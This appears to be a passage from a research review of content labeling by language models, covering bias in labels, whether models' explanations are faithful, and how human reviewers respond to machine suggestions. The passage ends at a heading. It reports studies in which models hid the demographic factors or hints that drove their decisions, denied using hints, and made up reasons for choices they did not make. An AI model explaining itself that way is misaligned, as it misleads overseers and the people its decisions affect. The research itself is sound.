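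All seven language models in the study had this tendency. Even when the researchers made them flag only as many comments as the crowd did, the models flagged non-toxic comments with four or more of these words 3.3 to 5.1 times as often as those with none.

Some of Haiku's false positives are probably correct labels for rudeness that the crowd missed, though that can't explain the flag on a friendly reading tip. The gap remained among comments that had received no vote for toxicity or any subtype such as insult (8.3% against 42.9%). But no worker called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, and many readers would consider it an insult. Replacing "you" with "they" also changes whom the comment insults, and no person relabeled the edited versions.

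The bias may be inherited. Online insults often address someone as "you", so a model could learn to associate the word with insults in pre-training. But Yue and Vance did not compare models before and after later training, so the bias could also have come from that stage.

#### Why kappa misses the pattern

Kappa depends only on how many errors of each kind a labeler makes, so moving the errors to different comments leaves it unchanged. Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every level of a discussion. A labeler catches 80% of them, but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top level and one percentage point more at each successive level of replies. Its kappa is 0.58, but its labels make discussions appear to grow more toxic with depth. If the same errors were spread evenly over the levels, kappa would stay the same and the false trend would disappear.

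Haiku's labels produced a false trend of this kind, because replies deep in a discussion say "you" more often than opening comments do.

An ordinary agreement check would have raised some doubt about these models, because their kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.33, while a single crowd worker scored 0.43. But it would have been a poor guide for choosing among them. When all seven models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, the two Claude models had the highest kappas and the largest false trends. Adding eight labeled examples to Haiku's prompt raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but strengthened its false trend. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself also strengthened the trend.

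## Do a model's explanations show its bias?

Agreement scores cover only the labels. A model's explanations can reveal bias in those labels only if the model mentions the factors that changed them, for example by giving a writer's dialect as a reason for calling a post toxic. The explanations can also be unfair themselves, if the model writes fuller or kinder ones for some groups than for others. Each problem needs its own test, because a model could write equally good explanations for every group and never mention the factor that biased its labels.

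### Factors that explanations leave out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first demonstrations that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. The researchers added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. This shifted the models' answers, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention the suggestion, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. Another test used ambiguous questions about two people, taken from a benchmark for social stereotypes. The researchers added weak evidence that made one person or the other a slightly more plausible answer. In some cases, the models chose the stereotyped person and cited this evidence as their reason.

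In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. They asked 100 times, and the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. For example, one explanation cited the 26-year-old's problem-solving skills in the first version, and another cited the 54-year-old's life experience in the second.

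*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models newer than GPT-3.5 that used a hint and denied having seen one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. For instance, the hint might only break a tie, while the written steps mostly determine the answer. Someone checking for bias still needs to know that the hint affected the answer.

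#### Comparing stated with actual influence

Matton and colleagues also developed a way to measure how well explanations match the factors that affect the answers. Another model lists the concepts in a question, such as the people's ages or wealth, and edits the question to change or remove one concept at a time. The researchers then calculate two numbers for each concept:

actual influence = average over the edits of D(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original)

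stated influence = share of explanations that imply the concept mattered

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the edit leaves the answer probabilities unchanged and is larger the more they change. The faithfulness score is the correlation between actual and stated influence, which ranges from −1 to 1.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must say which man is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined".

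| Concept | GPT-3.5: actual / stated | GPT-4o: actual / stated | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: actual / stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answers most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned what the men were doing, which hardly affected the answers. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the situation was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often named the man who asked for help, even though the situation was just as ambiguous. Mentioning a social group had apparently made it cautious, probably because of safety training, so the factor an explanation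 leaves out is not always a prejudice.

The scores can also mislead. GPT-3.5 had the highest score, but it was more than twice as likely to call the man asking for help incompetent when he was rich, and its explanations didn't mention wealth as a reason. Matton and colleagues used only 30 of these questions, which Turpin's team had designed to bring out unfaithful explanations. The uncertainty ranges for the three models overlap widely, so their ranking could be wrong.

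### A search for unverbalized biases

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues searched for such omissions on a larger scale. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if it shifts a model's decisions in one direction but the model rarely cites it as a reason. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. The search had five steps:

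1. A language model read a few applications and suggested factors that might influence a decision, such as gender, religion or tone.
2. Another model wrote two versions of each application that differed only in one factor.
3. The model under test reasoned about each version and made a decision.
4. Where the two decisions differed, a further model checked whether the reasoning for either version cited the factor. If it did so in more than 30% of these cases, the team dropped the factor.
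5. The team applied McNemar's test to the factors that remained.

McNemar's test excludes pairs with the same decision and checks whether the remaining pairs favor one version. Suppose the decisions differ in 100 of 1,000 pairs, with 70 applicants approved only in version A and 30 only in version B. The gap in approval rates is (70 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 4 percentage points. If the factor had no effect, each of the 100 differences would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The team used a stricter threshold than usual because it tested dozens of factors per model.

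#### One sentence about religion

Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, deciding that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either case.

Across the loan applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a gap too small to detect without a large sample. The published 95% interval for the gap is wide (0.4 to 7.0 points), partly because the team calculated it with a method for unpaired samples. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

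In another pair of applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income exceptionally high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure "a strong income level". Both remarks are reasonable on their own, so a reviewer would have to see them together to notice that Claude had judged the same income differently.

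The 12.4% probably understates how often Claude cited religion when it mattered. The models ran with some randomness and answered each version only once, so some decisions would have flipped even if the text had stayed the same. In the example with 100 flips, if all 30 flips toward version B were random, about 30 of the 70 toward version A would be random too, and the factor would have caused only about 40. If a model cited the factor in 12.4% of all flips, and only in flips the factor caused, it would have disclosed the factor in up to 31% of the flips it caused and still left it out of most of them.

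#### Which factors did the models mention?

The search found 52 unverbalized biases, with gaps between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models favored women and five favored Black candidates. In all three tasks, every gender bias favored women and every racial or ethnic bias favored minorities. Törnberg's results on hireability and names went in the same direction. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that later training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

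The models did cite many influential factors. In one hiring test, better English raised the interview rate by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited English proficiency in 79% of its responses. Larger and more obvious influences are more likely to appear in the reasoning, which partly explains why the unverbalized biases are small. The team dropped most of the suggested factors because the models mentioned them, many before testing whether they had any effect, so we can't calculate what share of influential factors the models disclosed.

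Mentioning a factor does not always inform the reader, either. Under the team's definition, a model counts as citing a factor even if it dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote in its reasoning about loans that demographic details were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If these details had changed the decision, the remark would have counted as disclosure even though it misled the reader.

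The team validated the search by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favor certain applicants without saying so. The search found 34 of 40 such biases and correctly set aside all 40 that the model was told to state openly. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to make it disclose more of its reasons. On the loan task, the team set aside 97.0% of factors as already mentioned for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 97.2% for a related model without that training.

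These were decisions about applicants, not content labels. Unstated factors might influence a content label less if the codebook defines the label clearly, or more if the post is short and ambiguous.

### Explanations for hate speech labels

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, compared explanations for content labels directly. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, and filled each with seven groups, including women, trans people, Muslims and immigrants. Four recent models from Chinese developers labeled every version and gave a reason. For the 325 hateful templates, the researchers calculated

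excess misses for a group = its share of missed cases − average share for the other six groups

All four models scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

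Hy4 labeled "I have so much disdain for these trans people" as hate speech because it targeted a protected characteristic. When the sentence said "women" instead, Hy4 did not label it hateful, calling it "strong personal dislike" without dehumanizing or violent content. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but caught at least one other. In 22 of these, it described the attack on women as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when explaining the label for another group. DeepSeek did the same in 9 of 16 such templates.

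These explanations never give the target's sex as a reason for leniency, so a reader who saw only the ones about women might accept them. Comparing them with the explanations for other groups shows that the model applied a different standard to women, which the labels alone could not show.

Ordinary usage may account for part of the difference, since "that woman" commonly refers to an individual, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which plainly attacks women in general. The counts are approximate because Wang and Song classified the explanations by automatically searching for certain phrases.

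They also added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell to 6.7 points with Hy4 and 2.6 with DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. DeepSeek now labeled "I really am just going to murder that woman" as not hateful, on the grounds that it did not target her as a member of a protected group. It labeled the same threat against each of the other six groups as hate speech.

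#### When the stated reason is real

The same definition does not mention immigration status. After Wang and Song added it, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, and explained that the definition did not list immigrants. Its excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Here the stated reason was probably true, because adding the definition changed the labels.

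Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons by removing the fault each one named. The models answered factual questions by choosing among several people or films, each with a short profile. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a film was that the profile lacked the director's date of death, Rastogi added a date and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

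With three small open models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did (an odds ratio of 3.57), but with three other models the difference was not significant. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing information. A reviewer could catch these errors by rereading the profile, but would need an experiment like Rastogi's to learn whether an accurate complaint had affected the choice.

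### Are explanations written differently for different groups?

Two people can get the same decision, one with a detailed explanation and the other with a curt dismissal. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) looked for such differences in explanations of hiring, medical triage, credit and legal decisions. Each of 80 scenarios had two versions that differed only in a demographic cue, usually a name. The prompt stated the decision, so the model only had to explain it. Five models produced 400 pairs of explanations, which Veldanda compared on eight measures, including length, tone, reading level and number of distinct reasons.

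Veldanda reports significant disparities on all eight measures, with p-values below 10⁻⁶², but the test can't show that the groups caused them. For each pair, Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two scores, then tested whether the typical difference was above zero. An absolute difference can't be negative, and it is zero only when the scores are equal. Explanations for two White men called Greg and Brad would usually differ somewhat, so the test would find a significant disparity there too.

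Suppose that the length of an explanation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the group has no effect. The average absolute difference between two explanations is then

2σ ÷ √π ≈ 1.13σ

If explanation lengths had a standard deviation of 25 words, two explanations would differ by about 28 words on average through random variation alone, close to Veldanda's average of 29.9. The effect sizes have the same problem. Each is the average absolute difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences, and random variation of this kind gives about 1.3. Veldanda found values from 0.46 to 0.86 and called the highest ones large.

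A same-group baseline would solve the problem:

excess difference = average |score(A) − score(B)| − average |score(A) − score(A′)|

Here A and B are names from different groups, and A and A′ are different names from the same group. Only an excess reliably above zero would show that changing the group matters more than changing the name within a group.

Signed differences are more informative because random variation in opposite directions cancels out. Veldanda reports them for five measures, and the table includes two of these. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

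| Comparison | Pairs | Words | Distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 105 | +17.3* | +1.25* |
| Racial minorities compared with White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older compared with younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims compared with Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55* |
| Several minority attributes combined | 35 | +3.5 | +0.23 |

Women received about 17 more words than men, and Muslims received fewer distinct reasons than Christians. Race made no significant difference on any of the five measures, although Veldanda opens with an imagined case in which a Black woman gets a curter rejection than a White man. Of the 25 signed differences, 4 were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The result for Muslims (p = 0.032) would not remain significant after a standard correction for 25 tests, and it comes from only eight scenarios.

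Qwen3 32B may have had a large influence on these averages. Its explanations differed in length by 74 words on average, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda limited each response to 512 tokens and removed Qwen's reasoning before measuring the rest, so the reasoning may have left too little room for some of the very short explanations.

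Veldanda also told two of the models to ignore personal characteristics or to write equally detailed explanations for everyone. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading level. Veldanda suggests that these differences may come from pre-training, which would make them an inherited bias. The result is weak evidence that pre-training is the cause, because these instructions wouldn't remove ordinary variation between two texts either.

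### Why an explanation tends to support its label

Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision in the same scenario, and the models did so. The ability to argue for either side comes from how a model writes. Once the label is in the text, the model chooses each word of the explanation according to

P(next word | codebook, post, label, explanation so far)

In most human writing, the reasons that follow a verdict support it, so a model trained on such writing will usually argue for the label, even if the label is wrong. The explanation may still name the right factors, because the model can draw on the post and the codebook.

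In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) uses a guessing game to illustrate the problem. A user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". When the user later asks for the number, the model answers "7". Suppose the user repeats the game many times, with randomness only in the last answer. The games are identical until then, so if the final answers vary, the model can't have settled on any of them earlier. Likewise, a model asked for an explanation can produce one at that moment rather than report a reason it already had. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) therefore argues that a convincing reason shows only that a model can generate reasons.

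#### Models that explain a choice they did not make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 15 models to choose the better of two chatbot replies, then told them they had chosen the other one and asked why it was better. Nine models almost always objected. The other six accepted the false claim in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, for example, called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused, clear and relevant.

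Some models relied on their earlier reasoning to notice the error. When their first answer had been only a label, four of the 15 models accepted the error significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This could matter for annotation projects that store only labels and ask for explanations later. In a similar experiment with 50 people, Wu secretly swapped 200 of their choices, and they missed 91% of the swaps.

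Even a label with no information about quality can affect a model's explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older kind of program. They labeled the summaries correctly, swapped the labels, or added an uninformative badge. The models' explanations shifted toward the labels although the summaries had not changed. The shift was much smaller when the models had to write notes with quoted evidence and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

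Models may also add reasons when a user asks for more. In an example from *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025), a model's output first indicated that its reasons for calling a text toxic were sufficient. When asked whether any outside information was needed, the model still generated more reasons, including "victim blaming", which had not appeared in its earlier output.

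#### Explanations written for training

Developers sometimes use this tendency to produce training data, as the meme project did with GPT-4o's explanations of human labels. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used the same approach for images. The explanations resembled those the models wrote without seeing the label, and editing the visual details mentioned in them tended to affect the models' decisions. But the comparison covered only cases where the model had predicted the right label on its own. Models are most likely to make up a justification to fit the label in the cases they got wrong, and the researchers say they can't rule this out.

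#### Does it help to ask for the explanation first?

If the model writes its explanation before the label, the label can't influence the wording, but the explanation may still leave out a factor that affects both. The models in *Biases in the Blind Spot* reasoned before deciding, and each still had at least one bias that it rarely cited, such as Claude's preference for loan applicants from minority religions.

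The label may not even follow from the explanation. In one example from *SMARTER* (2025), a Llama model explained that a post demeaned gay people and met the definition of hate speech, then labeled it "Normal". A reviewer can easily spot a contradiction like this, but not a factor that the explanation leaves out.

Reasoning before answering may still reduce the bias itself. Qwen's preference for China almost disappeared when it had to give its reasons before choosing. Arcuschin and colleagues also found hiring biases of about 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than the 6 to 12 points in an earlier study of the same résumés. The researchers in that earlier study had found that step-by-step reasoning reduces such gaps.

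## How well do people correct machine labels and explanations?

People who review a model's output can go wrong in two ways. They can accept a wrong suggestion (undercorrection) or reject a right one (overcorrection). Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measure the two rates as

undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions

overcorrection = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

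Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a reviewer accepts every label. The reviewed labels are 90% accurate and the overcorrection rate is 0%, but the undercorrection rate is 100% because the reviewer corrected none of the model's errors. Undercorrection is the more useful figure for bias, since it measures the share of the model's wrong labels that remain after review.

A reviewer may accept a wrong suggestion because they don't know enough to see the mistake, or because of anchoring, where seeing the suggestion shifts their judgment toward it. To distinguish these causes, researchers need a comparison group that sees no suggestions.

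Most experiments on reviewers concern errors in general. None of those described here changed a name or dialect to test whether reviewers miss more mistakes about some groups than others. Some come closer to measuring bias by showing whether reviewing shifts labels in a consistent direction, or whether left-leaning and right-leaning reviewers judge the same texts differently.

### Which errors do people catch?

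Beck and colleagues used a task with objective answers. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. For each of ten tables, participants marked a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on the same task.

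Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of the numbers copied from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the numbers that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants recognized that one suggestion was correct, a judgment that required knowledge of two methods for counting emissions from electricity. Everyone saw the same ten tables, so each rate is based on very few examples.

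A biased content label is probably more like a broken rule than a spelling error. If a model labels a harmless post toxic because of its dialect, the label looks like any other, and a reviewer has to apply the codebook to notice the mistake. The experiment did not test such labels. It also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much of the undercorrection came from anchoring.

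Participants who were more skeptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more right ones. Their attitudes were measured by a survey about AI and automation, which 1,230 participants had completed at least a week before the task. The link between skepticism and accuracy remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Since the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, something else about the skeptics might still explain the link. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably view AI favorably, and may therefore undercorrect when they check their own systems.

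Offering participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10% did not improve their work. People also reviewed later suggestions about equally well whether the first three had all been right or all wrong.

#### When a correction takes extra work

Half of the participants had to enter the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it incorrect. According to the paper's abstract, requiring a correction reduced engagement and led people to accept more wrong suggestions. But in the paper's results, accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68% against 66%), and the requirement made no difference to accuracy in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics.

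The two accounts are compatible. People who had to enter a number rejected fewer suggestions, whether wrong or right, so they missed more errors but also changed fewer correct answers. Seven tables counted toward the score, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones, and with this mix the two effects roughly canceled out. The abstract includes only the increase in missed errors.

A better model would change this balance. If nearly all its suggestions were right, reviewers' reluctance to reject them would raise overall accuracy, even though they would miss more of the model's mistakes. A team that judged its review process by accuracy alone might then see the extra work as an improvement.

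### Do suggestions change the labels people choose?

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included the comparison group that Beck and colleagues lacked. They had 410 annotators label quotes from community conversations, mainly 200 quotes from New York discussions about Covid-19 and vaccination. The codebook had 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who influenced a speaker's decision. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

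Some annotators worked without suggested labels. Others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a list of "suggested tags", as a list described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. These annotators could still choose any labels.

The researchers also calculated how well GPT-4 appeared to perform when they treated the people's labels as correct. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct) with recall (the share of correct uses that the model finds):

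F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, suppose people give a label to 20 quotes and the model gives it to 30, including 15 of those 20. Precision is 0.50, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.60. A perfect model would score 1 on all three.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
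| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labeled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average seconds per quote | 54 | 66–79 |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. The F1 score of 0.79 and the count of 19 come from the plain list.

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its F1 score rose only because people's labels had moved toward GPT-4's. A researcher who validated GPT-4 against the reviewed labels would partly be comparing the model with itself. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose for the same reason, from 0.44 to 0.79, when its own suggestions had guided the annotators.

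The shift could also change a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for vaccination. With suggestions, it tied for second with "Getting back to normal". A health department that read the reviewed labels might conclude that statistics matter much more to this community than the unaided labels suggest.

#### Were the reviewed labels worse?

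Schroeder and colleagues don't show that the suggestions made the labels less accurate. With 20 labels to consider, people working alone may overlook some that fit, and a suggestion can remind them. Unaided annotators agreed only poorly to moderately in a preliminary test, so their majority vote is an uncertain standard. Annotators who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, which makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

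Community workers had already labeled quotes from these conversations with the same codebook. Comparing both versions with their labels could have helped show which was closer to what the codebook's creators meant.

Even if the suggestions helped, the reviewed labels no longer provide an independent check. Higher agreement among reviewers does not show that the labels are correct, because the reviewers had all seen the same suggestions. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other more closely (F1 of 0.62) than either did with the unaided annotators, so using one model to check the other would not have revealed how they differed from the annotators.

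People who reviewed suggestions took longer on average, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference. But they reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community.

This experiment is more relevant to bias than the one on emissions because it measured a systematic shift in people's labels toward the model's. Schroeder and colleagues did not compare social groups, however. Their results suggest that if GPT-4 had overused a label for quotes by one group, reviewers would have kept much of the excess, but nobody has tested this with the study's materials. Specialists might also resist suggestions better than crowd workers do.

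### Explanations that argue for the wrong label

An explanation gives reviewers reasons they can check, which a label alone does not, but those reasons can also make a wrong label more convincing. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 2,400 people and 100 tweets in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*. Three annotators had already labeled each tweet hateful or normal, and the team chose 25 tweets for each possible number of "hateful" votes, from zero to three.

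GPT-3 wrote an explanation of why each tweet was hateful and another of why it was not, both in a short form and in a longer form that reasoned step by step. Different people then rated how hateful the tweets were from 1 to 5 after reading no explanation, one explanation or both. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the ratings without an explanation.

| Explanation shown | Normal tweets | Hateful tweets |
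|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, arguing "hateful" | 3.64* | 3.94 |
| Short, arguing "not hateful" | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Step by step, arguing "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Step by step, arguing "not hateful" | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Short, both sides | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, both sides | 3.13 | 4.11 |

The one-sided explanations nearly always moved the average rating toward the side they supported, by up to about half a point. When people read explanations for both sides, the average ratings stayed close to those of people who had read no explanation.

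An explanation could change readers' judgments even if they rated it unpersuasive on average. The short arguments that hateful tweets were not hateful scored an average of only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, yet the tweets' hatefulness ratings fell by an average of 0.39. The readers who found the arguments convincing may have been the ones who changed their ratings.

#### How many tweets did people misjudge?

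Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-3's explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. That figure is harder to interpret because the standard was other people's unaided opinion, not a correct answer. A tweet counted as misclassified if the majority verdict of three people who had read an explanation differed from that of three others who had not.

With so few raters per tweet, one person can decide the result. One tweet in the study said that people should ban Nazis before worrying about its author's posts. Without an explanation, three people rated its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4, so the majority found it not hateful. Three others read a GPT-3 explanation that described the tweet as playing down Nazi ideology. They rated it 4, 1 and 4, so the majority found it hateful. The explanation may have caused the change, but two groups of three people will sometimes disagree about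 a borderline tweet even without one.

The study had no comparison group without explanations to show how often people disagree by chance, so the 20% figure probably overestimates the harm. Short explanations of both sides left the averages almost unchanged but still produced many "misclassified" tweets, which also suggests the figure is too high. The shifts in the averages are better evidence that explanations mislead people, because chance disagreement would not be expected to follow the direction of the argument.

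Texts that presented both sides step by step led to the fewest misclassifications, but they averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them didn't scroll down to read everything. The number of misclassified tweets fell further when the researchers excluded those people, although people who read to the end may be more careful in general.

#### A newer test with legal categories

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on people reporting illegal posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report such posts, and users have to give reasons. The researchers showed 450 people in Germany a simulated social media feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Participants had to report the illegal posts and choose the legal provision each one broke.

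A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both AI groups, the help was correct for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other. The table gives the share of participants who chose the right provision.

| Type of help | AI correct | AI wrong |
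|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The difference when the AI was correct could be due to chance. If these figures are accurate, the arguments would lead to more accurate reports overall if the AI were wrong more than about 14% of the time. Decisions made with the arguments also took longer, with a median of 236 seconds against 204.

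The result supports Wang and colleagues' finding that people do better when they see both sides, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments. The single suggestion was also highlighted in advance, and removing the highlight alone might have helped. The main accuracy analysis compares only the two groups with AI help, so it doesn't show how much a wrong suggestion lowered people's accuracy compared with working alone.

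People were most easily misled when the wrong provision was close to the right one, such as public incitement to crime in place of incitement to hatred. They noticed the error more often when the suggested provision had nothing to do with the post. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study had similar trouble with plausible mistakes.

Two coders scored people's written reasons on four measures, including depth and coverage of the legal elements. They found no reliable difference between any of the three groups, even though the groups differed in how often they chose the right provision. These results don't support the abstract's claim that a single suggestion with a rationale can make people's own written reasons worse.

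This experiment and the one with GPT-3 measured how wrong advice affects people, but neither tested whether readers accept a bad argument more easily when the post is about a particular religion or nationality.

### When readers notice a bad explanation

The evidence most favorable to human review comes from *Explain the Flag*, whose eighteen raters gave lower scores to explanations of wrong flags. The main results don't separate scores for right and wrong flags, but they allow a comparison between languages. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 3.7, with scores out of 5.

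| Language | Flags that were right | Content score | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92% | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| French | 96% | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Greek | 75% | 3.35 | 4.12 |

In Greek, where a quarter of Claude's flags were wrong, the raters marked down the content of its explanations considerably more than their fluency. This is consistent with raters noticing when a well-written explanation supported a wrong flag. But wrong flags can't explain the whole drop, because a smaller Llama-based model was right more often than Claude in Greek (82%) and still received a slightly lower content score (3.19).

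The raters complained that the system exaggerated toxicity, and measurements showed that it tended to flag borderline texts as hate speech. This is a rare example of reviewers noticing that a system's errors lean in one direction, although the raters described the problem for texts in general, not for texts about a particular group.

These eighteen people were probably better reviewers than most. They worked with organizations concerned with hate speech, digital rights or online safety, and had attended a workshop on the task. They had also labeled the texts in the study, so they had practice applying the definition and may already have had a view of a text when they read the model's explanation. The annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, saw the suggestions before they had formed a view.

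The raters scored how good each explanation was but did not have to decide whether to overturn the flag. Someone might give a weak explanation 3 out of 5 and still leave the flag in place, so a low score doesn't count as a correction, and the study can't provide an undercorrection rate.

### Machine-written notes on X

Experiments last an hour at most and often use invented mistakes. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, is an example of review in daily use. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes a design in which models can write notes but only people can rate them.

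The notes are explanations, since they give reasons why a post is misleading and cite sources. Reviewing them is now a large task. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful in June 2026. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

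#### Do raters prefer the AI's notes?

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X for three months from November 2025. It searched for evidence with Grok-4-fast and wrote its notes with GPT-5-mini. They instructed it to use sources from across the political spectrum. They then compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

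Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, on a scale where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The preference was weaker when the same person had rated both kinds of note on one post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of these comparisons, the AI's note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%.

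X displayed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13.1% against 18.0%), but the comparison is unfair to the AI. The AI received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found the opposite over seven months, with 18.0% of all AI notes rated helpful and 8.9% of human notes. The choice of posts may explain much of this contradiction, because R Street counted human notes on every kind of post, while AI writers work on posts that users have already questioned. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, 18.0% of human notes were rated helpful, about twice the overall rate for human notes.

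#### Do raters see political bias?

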